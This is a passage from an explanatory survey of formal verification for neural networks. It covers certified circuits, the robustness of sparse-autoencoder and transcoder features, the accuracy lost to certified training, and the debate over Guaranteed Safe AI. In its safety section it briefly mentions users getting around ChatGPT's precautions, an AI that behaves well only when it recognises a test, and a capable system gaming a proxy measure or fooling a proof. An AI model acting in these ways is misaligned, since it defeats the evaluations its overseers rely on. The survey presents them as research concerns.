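Patching robustness resembles the pessimal ablation in the max-of-K proofs, but it covers only values that occur near x, so the test is easier to pass than it may seem. If the range around x shrank to nothing, the removed components would keep their original values, and even an empty circuit would pass. One run in the experiments did return an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues left out of their results. A patching-robust circuit therefore shows that small variations in the removed components don't matter much, though the components themselves may still matter.

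### One query for two networks

These guarantees compare a network with its circuit, but verifiers normally check one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, called a *siamese encoding*. To check input robustness, they give both halves the same input, fix the components removed from the circuit at constant values, and use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

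Because both halves of the joint network receive the same input, the verifier can cancel the terms they share. Suppose a network computes 3 × ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), the circuit keeps only the first term, and x lies between 0.5 and 1.2. The network's output then ranges from 1.5 to 3.8 and the circuit's from 1.5 to 3.6. Those ranges alone allow the outputs to differ by up to 2.3. In the joint network, the first term cancels and leaves ReLU(x − 1), which is at most 0.2.

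To check patching robustness, the encoding runs the full network on an input z near x and the circuit on x, and copies the activations of the removed components from the full network into the circuit. A version with three branches checks both kinds of robustness in one query.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Like a set of pixels, a useful circuit also has to be small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimality, using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The network combines six components with XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

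- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

Equal components cancel, so the network outputs x₂. Removing a component sets it to 0. A circuit is faithful if it still outputs x₂ for all four inputs.

| Kind | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six: removing v₁ breaks it, but removing v₆ changes nothing |
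| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃: removing v₂ and v₃ together would still work |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄: x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

One of the last two circuits reads x₂ directly, and the other recovers it by cancelling x₁. Even a proof that a circuit is faithful and subset-minimal therefore doesn't show that it is the only mechanism in the network.

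Stronger kinds of minimality generally need more calls to the verifier. The table shows how the number of calls grows with the number of components in the network, n, and the maximum number of calls needed for n = 72, the largest n in the experiments.

| Search | Growth | Calls for 72 components | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | log n | 7 | Quasi-minimal |
| Single pass | n | 72 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
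| Repeated passes | n² | 2,628 | Locally minimal |

Binary search puts the components in order and looks for a point at which removing one more breaks the circuit. In the XOR network, it tries removing v₁, v₂ and v₃ together, then v₁ alone. Both removals break the circuit, so it returns all six components after two calls. A single pass uses six calls and removes only v₆. A second pass would remove nothing more, because removing any one of the remaining five breaks the circuit, although keeping only v₁ would be enough.

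The search gets stuck because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. For example, v₁ alone gives the right output, but v₁ and v₂ together don't. If adding components never broke a faithful circuit (a property called *monotonicity*), a single pass would always end at a subset-minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if the circuit passes both robustness tests, the patching range includes the input range, and any mixture of activations from different inputs also occurs on some single input.

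The mixing condition is hard to meet. For example, two neurons that always have the same value violate it, because no input gives them different values. In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues made the patching range wider than the input range, but they don't report checking whether the mixing condition held.

Monotonicity also makes it possible to find the smallest circuit. The verifier searches for small groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each group, so the size of the smallest set with a member from every group is a lower limit on circuit size. For example, if removing either {a, b} or {a, c} breaks the network, {a} covers both groups and the lower limit is one component. If the smallest set also passes verification, no smaller circuit exists. On the digit network, checking groups of up to three neurons took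 thousands of calls per image. Some circuits from the single pass matched the lower limit.

### Certified circuits against sampled ones

Hadad and colleagues compared their proof-based method with a version of the same single-pass search that used tests on sampled images instead. Each circuit came from a batch of three images. The components were neurons in the digit network. In the other networks, they were *filters*, pattern detectors that scan the whole image. TaxiNet predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft.

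| Network | Components | Sampling: size | Sampling: input-robust | Certified: size | Certified: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| TaxiNet, convolutional | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Sampling took less than a third of a second on average. The certified circuits were all robust by construction and only slightly larger, so the main drawback of the guarantee on these networks was the extra time it took. The robustness rates exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out while checking the sampled circuit.

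The comparison probably understates how well sampling can work. The sampling search removes components until removing another would push the difference past δ on the three images, so a slight change to an image can easily do the same. Using a stricter δ during the search or including a few deliberately difficult images might fix many of these circuits in seconds, but Hadad and colleagues didn't test either change.

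A circuit can keep the correct label's score within bounds and still give a different answer, because a rival label's score could rise. Another test on MNIST therefore required the correct label to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. By this measure, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, and they had 5.2 neurons on average, against 12.0 for the certified ones.

Certified circuits grow quickly as the range of inputs widens. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε on MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the average circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 34 neurons. On TaxiNet, when they doubled ε to 0.01, the average circuit contained 7.9 of the 8 filters.

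The results for patching robustness were similar. Excluding timeouts, which reached 31% on CIFAR-10, circuits found by overwriting components with zeros or averages passed the certified test in 33% to 63% of cases. On MNIST, the certified circuits were smaller than those found with zeros (17.0 neurons versus 20.0), probably because activations from a nearby image disturb the network less than zeros do.

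None of these guarantees shows that a different set of images would lead to the same circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses random deletion of examples to certify that the circuit stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset. It leaves individual components undecided where it can't certify them. A stable circuit could still be an inaccurate account of the network.

### Replacement networks for language models

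Even a small circuit of neurons in a language model can be hard to interpret, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a *replacement network*, which replaces part of the model and is easier to interpret. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a verifier to measure how closely such networks match the models they replace.

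A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the *residual stream*. Each of the model's layers adds to it twice, first with attention and then with an MLP, which processes each token separately. A *sparse autoencoder* reads the residual stream h and tries to reproduce it:

SAE(h) = W₂ φ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ ≈ h.

W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are trained weights and constants, and φ is a function such as the ReLU that sets most of its outputs to zero. Each output of φ is a feature. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token and the autoencoder has 24,576 features, of which about 74 are active on a typical input at layer 6. Another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

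A *transcoder* has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. It therefore replaces the MLP's calculation.

### How paraphrases change the features

Ladner and Althoff describe a safety auditor who reads the features for the word "culture" in a request about culturing a sample with laboratory equipment. In Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight most active features concern biology. They replaced "someone" with "somebody" in the request, then searched activations close to those of the original and reworded requests. They found one where all four biology features had dropped out of the top eight. An auditor who relied on those features might then approve the request.

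They ran a broader test on models from five families, comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change. The table gives the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either list, averaged over layers. An overlap of 0.79 means the lists share about 18 features, and 0.13 means about 5.

| Model | Replacement network | One synonym | All earlier content words | Full rephrasing |
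|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
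| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The paper reports drops of 73% for one synonym and 95% for a full rephrasing, but both figures come only from the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder. Most of the other replacement networks kept well over half of their top features when one word was replaced with a synonym.

Real paraphrases may also change the top features less than the table suggests. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations of its paraphrases and drew the smallest box around them, so that each number in the residual stream could vary separately between its lowest and highest recorded value. They then searched the box for the point that changed the top features most, which may not be the activation of any paraphrase. For example, if two sentences differ in all 768 numbers, their box has 2⁷⁶⁸ corners, and only two of them are activations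 of those sentences.

### δ-equivalence

Stable features aren't enough to make a replacement network trustworthy. A network that activated the same harmless features on every input would have a perfect overlap score and reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measure how far the replacement network's output can be from what it is meant to reproduce. A sparse autoencoder is *δ-equivalent* to the model on a set H of activations if

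max over i of |hᵢ − SAE(h)ᵢ| ≤ δ for every h in H.

If h is (2.0, −1.0) and the autoencoder returns (1.7, −0.9), the gap at that point is 0.3, the larger of the two errors. For a transcoder, the condition applies to the gap between its output and the MLP's.

As in the siamese encoding, the verifier checks a joint network that subtracts one output from the other. An autoencoder has only one nonlinear step, so the verifier can enclose that step between straight lines and multiply the matrices on either side into a single 768-by-768 matrix. This avoids tracking 24,576 features separately, which would take a lot of memory. On a laptop, verification took a median of about 1.4 minutes per sentence and layer.

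For each sentence, the verifier finds the smallest δ it can prove, and an attack finds the largest gap it can demonstrate. The true worst case lies between these two values. In layer 1 of GPT-2, the proved bound for the autoencoder was typically below 1, about as large as the changes that the paraphrases cause in the residual stream. The bounds grew in later layers, and Ladner and Althoff consider the gaps there too large for meaningful interpretation. Looseness in the verifier can't fully explain this growth, because the gaps found by the attack grew too.

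Part of the growth could come from scale. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so its values tend to get larger, and the same percentage error then gives a larger δ. But other evidence also suggests a weakness in late layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well transcoders for larger Gemma 3 models reproduce the direction in which an MLP's output moves when its input changes slightly. This measure doesn't depend on scale. In late layers, the transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simpler method that keeps only some of the MLP's own neurons.

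A small δ doesn't guarantee stable features either. For full rephrasings in layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the verifier proved a median gap of at most 1.9. But the autoencoder activates only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features, and for 131,037 of them, the verifier couldn't prove either that the feature would always be among those 32 or that it never would.

### Retraining the autoencoder

Ladner and Althoff then trained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder further with *verification-aware training*, a technique developed to make other networks easier to verify. It penalises both the usual reconstruction error and the size of the region of possible errors that the verifier computes. This reduced the median proved bound by about 90%, to roughly 50. The paper also reports that the volume of possible errors shrank by a factor of 10⁷⁷⁹, which is the same roughly tenfold reduction raised to the power of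 768.

A bound of 50 is still very loose. In the typical box at that layer, no number varies by more than about 0.7 in either direction, so the proven bound on reconstruction error is about 70 times that variation. The true worst-case error may be smaller.

Retraining also makes ordinary reconstruction worse. Ladner and Althoff say it gets "slightly" worse and report a mean squared error of 16.0 on unchanged sentences, but they give no figure for the original autoencoder. Another of their tests suggests that it gets worse by more than that. When every number could vary by only 0.01, which is close to no variation, the median proved bound rose from about 11 before retraining to about 30 afterwards. A form of retraining that uses fewer resources, because it makes only low-rank changes to the weights, had a mean squared error of 123 at its default setting.

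The retrained autoencoder activates only 13.9 features per input on average, down from 74.4. Ladner and Althoff count this as a gain in interpretability, but reconstruction also got worse, so the shorter list of features may be a cruder description.

Only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20 throughout the box, little better than before retraining. To prove that a feature stays, the verifier takes the feature's lowest possible value and checks that fewer than 20 other features could reach it. More features may stay in the top 20 in practice, since this count assumes that all the other features can reach their maximum values at once. The measure also fits the retrained autoencoder poorly, because with about 14 active features, its top 20 will often include inactive ones.

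### Is the model changing too?

Ladner and Althoff attribute the low retention partly to GPT-2, which changes its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. If the model processes a paraphrase differently, a faithful replacement network's features should differ too. An autoencoder's features also depend only on the residual stream, so they change only if the model's activations do.

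This argument is reasonable, but the 21% figure gives it limited support. GPT-2 kept its prediction for the other 79%, and Ladner and Althoff don't report whether the features were more stable in those cases. The top prediction is also a crude measure of what happens inside the model. It can switch between two nearly equal candidates after a tiny change, or stay the same while the computation behind it changes. As long as the proved reconstruction error is much larger than the effect of a paraphrase, δ-equivalence can't show whether a change in the features matches an important change in the model.

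*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) uses a comparison more closely tied to the model's behaviour. It feeds the autoencoder's reconstruction into the rest of the model and examines the resulting predictions. An error with little effect on the later layers would then receive little weight, whereas δ weights every error by its size alone.

### From one layer to a whole model

Each of Ladner and Althoff's proofs covers one layer, one word in one sentence, and one box of activations recorded at that layer. An unrecorded paraphrase may produce activations outside the box. The proofs also don't cover how a change in wording propagates through the model, because the bounds become too loose after several layers of attention and MLPs.

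Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each layer separately and then proving that its outputs stay inside the box assumed for the next layer. At layer 6 of GPT-2, their boxes are about five times too small for this, and widening them greatly increases the bounds. In a test where every number could vary by the same amount, raising that amount from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the retrained autoencoder's median bound from about 95 to about 18,000. They suggest giving the verifier more time and retraining parts of the language model itself to make its outputs vary less.

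Even a proof for every layer would cover only the replacement network's features. Ladner and Althoff warn that a dangerous concept may go unobserved if none of those features represents it.

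## Accuracy given up to make a network verifiable

Developers can train or build a different network that is easier to analyse, instead of working harder to analyse the one they have. The new network is usually less accurate. Similarly, retraining GPT-2's autoencoder tightened its proved error bound but made its ordinary reconstructions worse.

### Training against a bound

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. *Certified training* uses a loss based on the worst case over a set of allowed changes to each example. Let y be the right label for an image x, and let uᵢ be an upper bound on how far the score of a wrong label i can exceed the score of y for any image within ε of x. The loss is then

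log(1 + Σ e^(uᵢ)),

where the sum covers all the wrong labels. If every uᵢ is negative, no allowed change can alter the label, so lowering this loss favours networks that are both right and easy to prove right.

The bounds usually come from interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation. If each input to a layer can vary by ε in either direction, a neuron's range before its ReLU extends in each direction by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Weights of opposite sign therefore never cancel, and the surest way to narrow the range is to shrink the weights.

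A two-neuron network can show how this can penalise useful computation. Suppose it has to recognise patches of medium brightness, where the brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One neuron computes h₁ = ReLU(x), the other computes h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the output is t = h₁ − 2h₂. The output rises from 0 for black to 0.5 for mid-grey, then falls back to 0 for white. The network classifies a patch as medium if t is above 0.2.

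For a patch with x = 0.6 and changes of up to 0.1, h₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and h₂ between 0 and 0.2. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂ and gives a lower limit of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for t, which is too low to prove the answer. But t never falls below 0.3, because h₂ reaches 0.2 only when h₁ is 0.7.

Certified training penalises the network for this failure, although it can't happen. Training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the weight of 2 on h₂. Interval arithmetic can prove the answer once the weight is below 1.5, but the network needs a weight of at least 1.6 to reject a white patch. If nothing else changes, a network that passes the check will classify white patches as medium.

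Current methods soften the penalty by mixing it with *adversarial training*, which searches for a harmful change to each training image and trains the network on the changed image. The true worst-case loss is at least the loss on that image and at most the interval loss, so a weighted average of the two may be closer to it than either. The average isn't a bound, but this doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

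### The cost on CIFAR-10

The table compares several methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects. *Standard accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. *Certified accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier also proves that no allowed change to the image would change the network's answer. For the two values of ε, each brightness value can change by up to 2 or 8 steps out of 255.

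| Training method | ε = 2/255: standard | certified | ε = 8/255: standard | certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.3% | not reported | 91.3% | not reported |
| Adversarial (EDAC) | 89.2% | about 0% | 79.0% | about 0% |
| Intervals only (IBP) | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR, retuned | 82.0% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

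The first three rows come from *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark that trains every method under the same conditions. SABR applies interval arithmetic only to a small region around the harmful image that an attack finds. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains a network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" on attacked images while lowering the interval loss. All the methods except SortNet use a seven-layer convolutional network.

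Compared with ordinary training, AD-CERT lowers standard accuracy by 12 percentage points at the smaller ε and 38 at the larger one. In return, the verifier can prove robustness for about 65% and 36% of the test images, respectively. For the adversarially trained networks, it could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each.

A single pair of standard and certified accuracies can mislead, because every method has settings that trade one for the other. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) therefore searched for the full range of best trade-offs in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They found that the older methods had been poorly tuned and that progress at the larger ε had stalled. At that ε, the interval-based methods in the table all reach a certified accuracy of 35% to 36%. Kaulen and colleagues don't count differences within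 half a percentage point as improvements, because retraining with a different random seed can change accuracy by that much.

Kaulen and colleagues also point out that researchers commonly tune these methods on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen's team tuned on separate images, the results at the smaller ε were always worse. The published accuracies, including the team's own retuned ones, are therefore somewhat too high.

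### Networks with most weights set to zero

Other developers change a network to make it easier for people to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections to trace.

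The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance above a fixed level. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

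This readability reduces capability. When Gao and colleagues kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, circuits became smaller but the models predicted code less well. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better, so developers can offset the loss with a larger model and more computation. But Gao and colleagues call such models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had not been able to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

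Ablation evidence of the kind described in section 1 supports these explanations but does not prove them. Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside a circuit with average values and found that the model could still do the task. One explanation also predicted a new failure. The circuit it describes measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, which suggests that a longer list should dilute the signal. The model did make mistakes on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar capability.

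A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models. This evidence is also empirical. Sparse weights should also help with proofs, since they leave fewer interactions to bound. Gross suggested pushing useless small values towards zero for the same reason.

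### Programs and decision trees in place of networks

A more drastic approach is to discard the network and keep only the algorithm it learned. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, did this automatically for small recurrent networks, the type that ARC studied in AlgZoo. Their method, MIPS, looks for a pattern that lets it translate a network's hidden values into whole numbers or bits. For example, if a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the network is probably storing a whole number, because these values equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5.

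MIPS then tabulates how these numbers change at each step and searches for a short formula that fits the table. In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden values form four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. The result is a Python program that does the same job as the network.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model asked to write programs from examples of the same tasks, solved 30, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. MIPS's success rate would be lower if it included every task Michaud and colleagues tried, because they left out those on which the network itself didn't reach 100% accuracy. MIPS's programs for the 32 solved tasks had no measured loss of accuracy, but it produced no working program for the other 30.

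Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program got every test example right. Passing those tests doesn't prove that the program is correct or that it always agrees with the network. A short program that handles whole numbers is much easier to verify than a network, but someone still has to verify it.

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained decision trees to imitate networks that had learned by trial and error to play games or control machines. A decision tree chooses an action by asking simple questions, such as whether a ball is to the left of a paddle. Their method, VIPER, gives more weight to situations in which a wrong action would have serious consequences, so the tree can differ from the network where the choice hardly matters.

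"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" trained decision trees to imitate neural networks. It proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. For a version of Atari Pong, it proved that a tree's choices were robust to small changes in its input. In all three cases, the tree earned as much reward as the original network. But these trees worked from a few quantities, such as positions and speeds, and a tree that worked from the pixels of a camera image would probably need far more branches. The first two proofs also depend on a mathematical model of how the ball or the pole moves.

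### Certifying only some decisions

A developer who can't replace a whole network may still be able to replace it for the easy cases. *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks* (Brassart and Simon) combines a large network with one or more much smaller ones for yes-or-no decisions. The system answers "yes" if any of the networks does. A program can convert a small enough network into a *decision diagram*, a logical flowchart that makes many properties quick to check.

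Suppose a proof shows that a small network's decisions don't depend on an applicant's gender. If the small network approves someone, it would also have approved the same person with a different gender, and the large network can't reverse either approval. The guarantee therefore holds for the whole system on that decision.

The table gives the share of the system's correct "yes" decisions that at least one small network also made. The *F1 score* combines the share of a network's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true "yes" cases it finds.

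| Dataset | Covered, one small network | Covered, three small networks | F1, large network alone | F1, with three small networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas (reoffending) | 75% | 87% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Titanic (survival) | 80% | 95% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes (diagnosis) | 87% | 97% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Adult (income) | 94% | 97% | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The loss of accuracy is small but usually not zero, although Brassart and Simon claim to cover up to 94% of decisions with no loss. It may be larger than the table shows, because converting the data to yes-or-no features also weakens the large network. Elsewhere in the paper, they quote an F1 score of 0.85 for the Titanic data.

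The coverage figures exclude every "no" decision. This is a serious gap for fairness, since the people most likely to complain of discrimination are those who were turned down. Covered decisions can also be wrong. On the Adult data, three small networks gave a "yes" to 28% of the people who should have received a "no", and the large network could not correct these errors.

The paper also reports no proved property for any of the four datasets, so these figures describe decisions that could be verified but have not been shown to be. Converting a network with ten hidden neurons took 102 seconds on average for 20 inputs and 45 minutes for 25. The Adult data has 113 inputs, far too many for this method to handle if the time kept growing at that rate.

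### Is the trade-off necessary?

Some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. If allowed changes could turn two images with different correct labels into the same image, no classifier can be robustly correct on both. This probably explains little of the loss on CIFAR-10, because people can still recognise photographs after changes of 8/255.

The NP-hardness of verification doesn't make the trade-off necessary either, because a network that is easier to verify might compute the same function. The brightness example has one:

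t = 0.5 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x).

This network also has two neurons and gives the same output as the first for every brightness from 0 to 1. When x lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the first ReLU is at most 0.2 and the second is 0, so interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of exactly 0.3 and proves the answer. The earlier bound was loose because of how the first network computed t, not because of the task.

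Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) that for any continuous function, there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as desired and for which interval arithmetic gives nearly exact bounds. The theorem doesn't show that the network is small or that training would find it.

Comparison with adversarially trained networks gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy present methods lose unnecessarily. At ε = 2/255, adversarial training reduces standard accuracy only from 91.3% to 89.2%, and Mao and colleagues found that the network withstood strong attacks on 72.4% of the test images. If those attacks found every weakness, a perfect verifier would certify 72.4%, and the network would beat AD-CERT on both standard and certified accuracy. On this estimate, making the network robust lowers standard accuracy by about 2 points, and making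 it verifiable lowers it by another 10. At 8/255, the corresponding figures are 12 and 25 points. Stronger attacks might reveal more weaknesses, in which case even a perfect verifier would certify fewer images.

For networks that have already undergone certified training, a better verifier would prove robustness on few additional images. AD-CERT's networks withstood attacks on 68.4% of images at the smaller ε and 36.7% at the larger one, at most 3.3 points above what the verifier proved. Most of the accuracy is lost earlier, when training rules out networks that couldn't be verified.

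Training with tighter bounds has so far usually made the results worse, although it seems the obvious remedy. Researchers attribute this to losses that are hard to minimise because they jump or change sharply as the network's weights change. Putting less emphasis on the interval loss works better, up to a point. When Melis and colleagues did this on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs with 200 labels, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Too much emphasis on the interval loss can therefore reduce both kinds of accuracy.

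SortNet instead builds part of the bound into its design, which ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input. This gives it the highest certified accuracy in the table at 8/255, about 4.5 points above AD-CERT, with slightly better standard accuracy. The 35% to 36% plateau is therefore a limit of interval-based training on ordinary ReLU networks, and other designs can exceed it. At 2/255, however, SortNet does much worse than AD-CERT.

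On easier tasks, almost no accuracy is lost. For handwritten digits, ordinary training reaches 99.5% standard accuracy, while AD-CERT reaches 99.3%, with 98.5% certified accuracy against pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Durand found that adding certified training to a fast form of adversarial training can also prevent *catastrophic overfitting*, but only in some experimental settings. In catastrophic overfitting, the network suddenly loses its robustness to stronger attacks.

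Poor tuning also accounts for part of the reported loss of accuracy on photographs. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues had already tuned SABR systematically and obtained 77.9% standard and 63.6% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues later found settings for the same method and network design that gave 80.2% and 64.4%.

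## Whether a safety claim needs a proof

Making a network easier to verify usually makes it less accurate, and that loss is justified only if a safety claim needs a proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that AI systems as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear plants will need proofs or guarantees nearly as strong. ARC is instead trying to build estimates good enough to train a network against.

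### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. Even a long record without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. They write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without needing its test driver, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing its first million without a failure.

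Their alternative, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification. For an AI that manages a power grid, the world model could describe how current flows, and the specification could forbid overloading any line. The verifier would check each action the AI proposes before the grid carries it out.

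This guarantee concerns the consequences of a network's outputs, whereas the proofs in earlier sections concern the outputs themselves. It also doesn't require a proof about the network's weights, because the AI can remain a black box if the verifier approves each action separately.

The case for this approach depends on four premises:

- someone can specify the harm;
- someone can describe the situations that the system will face;
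- a verifier can compute a tight enough bound;
- the system can't fool the proof.

### Can anyone specify the harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that specifying harm becomes difficult for general-purpose systems. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and how, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could specify something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a capable system might satisfy that measure while causing harm the measure doesn't capture. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

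In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that a chatbot's developer can't know whose beliefs to model, because the chatbot's answer could end up in a political speech or in an email to a stranger. Even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to Dickson and others, concedes that the approach is not promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. The approach suits problems such as managing power grids and supply chains, where a specification can list the states to avoid without capturing everything people value.

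The reply also describes the *black-box simplex architecture*, which needs even less from the specification. It pairs an advanced controller with a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier only has to show, by looking as few as two steps ahead, that the advanced controller keeps the system in a state from which the cautious one could still make it safe. If the advanced controller is about to move the system outside those states, the cautious one takes over.

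This is a good answer for power grids, but it narrows the original claim. A general-purpose model could propose grid settings, and its developer could verify each one. That guarantee wouldn't cover the model's conversations with the public.

### Can anyone describe the world?

A proof about a world model establishes nothing about the world if the model is wrong. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified properties of its landing software but did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed. In one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

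Dickson's main biological example is a proposal to prove that a DNA synthesiser will not produce anything harmful. He argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

The reply is that a safety proof needs a *sound* model, which need not be precise. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. To show that a virus can't infect people, a verifier could check that none of its proteins can interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. This check doesn't require simulating a human body.

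This kind of model is conservative, so the check would also reject some useful gene therapies. The model covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, using gene editing to insert a sequence directly into a human cell. A sound model has to include every relevant route, and a proof can't show that its writers thought of them all.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of a widely used software-testing library, makes a similar objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says a world model only moves the problem, because its builders still have to convince everyone else that it matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong.

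Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least states them openly. They also show how to allow for error. If the chance that the model goes wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this is only about 37%. Guaranteeing 99% over the same number of steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. Nobody can prove the value of ε, so the final figure depends on an estimate, however rigorous the rest of the argument is.

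Another reason for optimism, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can plan reliably in the real world, so if such an AI is possible, a sufficiently accurate world model should be possible too. But a model accurate enough for planning may not be accurate enough for a safety proof, because a dangerous plan has to work in only one way, while the proof has to cover every way in which something could go wrong. The AI's own model of the world might also be as hard to read as the rest of its weights.

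### Can a verifier compute the bound?

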